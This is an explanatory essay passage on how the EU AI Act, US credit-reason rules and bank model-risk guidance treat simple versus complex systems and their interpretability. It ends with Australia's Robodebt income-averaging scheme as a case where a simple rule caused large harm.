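Some laws and official guidance exempt simple systems or add duties for very large ones. Others require that someone be able to understand a system's output or explain a decision.

### Software too simple for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers only "AI systems", meaning roughly machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. One of its recitals (explanatory passages at the start of an EU law) distinguishes these from "simpler traditional software systems". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain where the Commission thinks the line falls. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. They leave out four groups:

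| Group | Example | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that speed up established calculations | A model that approximates cloud physics for a weather forecast | They don't go beyond basic data processing |
| Basic data processing | Finding all customers who bought a product last month | It follows fixed human instructions, without learning, reasoning or modelling |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by preset rules | They don't learn from data |
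| Simple prediction | Using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's | A basic statistical rule performs as well |

Whether the Act covers a rule depends mostly on where the rule came from, and parameter count plays no part. If a lender's staff wrote the loan rule, the Act probably wouldn't cover it, because people alone defined it, but it probably would if software learned the same three weights from past loans. The two versions would make identical decisions and be equally easy to read.

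The exclusions don't correspond to how well people can understand a system either. A strong chess program lacks functional interpretability even if its method is easy to explain. The simple prediction group depends on performance, so read literally, it would include a network with a billion parameters that forecasts no better than an average, however opaque the network was.

The guidelines are also hard to apply. They list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, yet leave out the chess program, which works by searching. They mention linear and logistic regression in the passage on tools that speed up calculations, which could be read to mean that regression models are never AI systems. On that reading, the pneumonia project's logistic regression would have been exempt, although it had learned the dangerous rule about asthma. A narrower reading seems better, because all the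 examples in that passage are tools for faster computation and the Commission elsewhere treats learning from labelled data as a standard AI technique. When the Commission first published the guidelines, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to them in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

The Commission excludes these systems because they have little capacity to analyse patterns or adjust their own output. The Act's strictest duties are for risks the EU considers specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour, bias and a lack of transparency. A fixed average is unlikely to behave unpredictably, so its simplicity is a fair sign that this risk is low, but it doesn't show that using the average will be harmless.

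### A threshold measured in training compute

The Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as the largest language models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). The Commission's *General FAQ* states that a developer of such a model must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. A lower figure, 10²³ operations, helps to identify which models are general-purpose.

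The legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations measures the training procedure, not the finished model. By a common rule of thumb, training a standard transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would then cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 10 billion after about 170 trillion. The two could therefore fall on the same side of the threshold even though one has ten times as many parameters.

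Compressing a model doesn't necessarily exempt it from the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it came from did.

The threshold is set in training compute, which the Commission proposed as a proxy for "generality and capability" in a draft of its guidelines for these models, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The main practical advantage of compute is that it is easy to check. Ten thousand chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second will pass 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, so a developer can predict before training starts when a model will cross the threshold, and a regulator can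 check the figure against hardware records. Capability tests are slower, open to dispute and mostly impossible until the model exists.

Training compute will sometimes be a poor proxy for a model's capabilities, because a better training method can produce the same capabilities with less compute and a wasteful one can use a lot of compute and achieve little. The Act allows for both cases. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and the developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model lacks the capabilities in question. The Commission must also update the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

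This seems the most defensible use of size in any of these texts, because size is used only to select models for closer examination. This doesn't imply that anyone understands the models below the threshold. But the correction for small models works only if someone has already noticed that one is unusually capable.

### What the Act requires people to understand

The Act's duties about understanding apply mostly to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as lifts.

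Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 86 lets people seriously affected by a decision based on such a system demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

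Articles 13 and 14 require something closer to functional interpretability, and Article 86 requires an explanation of an individual decision. None of the three requires mechanistic interpretability, since a person can interpret a risk score of 80 percent, and know when not to trust it, without knowing how the parts of the network produced it. They also don't limit a model's size or require a readable model, so a large network with good post-hoc explanations could meet all three.

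Article 86 doesn't expressly require explanations to be faithful, though a court might well hold that a false explanation isn't meaningful. Article 14 sensibly mentions overreliance, since people in the apartment experiments sometimes corrected a model's mistakes less when they could see its weights.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. Articles 13 and 14 were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The EU postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules weren't ready in time. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

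The amendment left the starting date of Article 86 at 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It is therefore unclear how much people can use this right before December 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before modern machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or say how to get them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

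The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues the rule, officially interprets it in *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't omit a principal reason, even one, such as the age of a car, whose connection with repaying a loan is unclear to the applicant. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

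The interpretation also suggests ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Take the applicant with savings but no income or job, who scored 2 under the loan rule when 3 was needed. There are two ways to score exactly 3: with income alone, or with savings and a job. If both are equally common, the comparison is:

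| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Savings | 2 | 1 | none |
| Job | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lender would give income as the first reason and employment as the second, in the same order as their Shapley values. These reasons are faithful, but the applicant wouldn't learn from them that a job alone would have been enough.

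The comparison is easy for a linear model or a generalized additive model without interactions, because each gives every factor its own points. A random forest or a neural network doesn't, so the lender needs a post-hoc method to divide the score among the factors. The official interpretation permits other methods if their results are substantially similar, but gives no method for checking this when a model has no separate points.

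In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give accurate reasons for an adverse decision, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate them. The agency said the duty to give reasons is meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their chances.

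The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, so the circular no longer has official standing. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the agency withdrew 67 documents at once because it had decided to stop issuing guidance in general, and it did not dispute their content. The statute, Regulation B and the official interpretation remain in force, so lenders must still give applicants accurate reasons whatever model they use.

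A newer rule, effective 21 July 2026, changed other parts of Regulation B. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the agency now holds that the Act doesn't prohibit neutral-looking practices merely because they harm a protected group more. Lenders can still compare approval rates between groups, but under the new rule an unequal result wouldn't by itself violate the Act. Knowing which factors a model uses may therefore matter more.

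The credit rules require lenders to give reasons for their decisions however simple their models are, so a lender with a three-weight formula has the same duty as one with a huge neural network. The duty is modest, because it requires only a faithful account of which factors mattered in a single decision. A lender can provide that without understanding the rest of the model.

### What bank regulators count as a model

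American bank regulators, by contrast, use simplicity to help decide what counts as a model. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank will lose money or misjudge its position because of a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a "complex quantitative method" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, thinks the agencies wanted to cover fewer systems and to help banks that had been unsure what counted as a model.

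The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies plan to ask for information about them, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance therefore excludes both the simplest calculations and the most complex systems. The agencies seem to think that the simplest calculations need less attention and that the most complex systems need their own rules. In the meantime, they expect banks to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

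For the models it covers, the guidance treats complexity as one of several sources of risk. A model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions it needs, but the bank must also consider what the output is for and how much money depends on it. The agencies also warn that even a sound, accurate model is risky if people misuse it. This approach is better than the guidance's definition of a model, because a simple model behind a large loan portfolio can deserve more scrutiny than an intricate one that nobody relies on. A spreadsheet sum doesn't count as a "model", so it never gets this assessment under the guidance, even if the same portfolio depends on it.

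The banking agencies' guidance does not require a bank to understand how a model works. To check that a model's design is sound, a bank may examine the theory behind it, but for some models the agencies consider interpretability measures or comparisons with other models more practical. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank won't face criticism solely for ignoring it, but the agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

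### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a simple calculation can do. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. Payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office mostly had annual figures. When its figure didn't match what someone had reported, the welfare department asked that person to explain the difference, sometimes for work done years earlier. If the person didn't reply or couldn't provide the details, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the income for every fortnight.

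Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200 (these figures are invented). Someone has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives $500 each time. They then find a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stop claiming. Their annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be $100, so the system counts $400 of each of the 13 payments as overpaid and calculates a debt of $5,200, although they owe nothing.

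The calculation is reliable only for people with steady earnings, but many welfare recipients move in and out of casual work. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

By almost any definition in use, the rule was both simple and interpretable. It took one division, which anyone could work through by hand, and officials could predict its output exactly. It had none of the tangled parts that make some small models hard to understand. The mistake was treating its output as proof of a person's actual income. An average isn't evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight, and the law required such evidence before the government could claim a debt. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014,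 before the scheme began. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against averaging in individual cases, but the department neither appealed those rulings nor stopped using averages.

The design also removed checks that might have caught the errors. Staff had previously used the tax figures as a reason to investigate, often by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that they didn't owe the money. The designers understood the rule, but many of the recipients who needed to challenge it didn't know that the department had averaged their income.

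None of the European or American rules would have suited such a scheme. Division by 26 is a fixed rule written by people, so under the Commission's guidelines it would probably not be an AI system, and the right to an explanation in Article 86 wouldn't apply. The American bank guidance excludes simple arithmetic. A notice modelled on the credit rules could have given "income" as the reason for the debt without disclosing the averaging, because lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted. These laws were written for other purposes, so this isn't necessarily a fault in them, but an exemption for simple systems is safe only if some other law covers the harm those systems can do.

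In November 2019, in a case brought under ordinary administrative law by a recipient, Deanna Amato, the Australian government conceded that a debt based on income averaging was invalid. A royal commission that reported in 2023 recommended that, wherever the government automates decisions, the government should explain the process in plain language, let independent experts examine the rules and give people a clear way to seek a review. The commission didn't limit these recommendations to complex systems.
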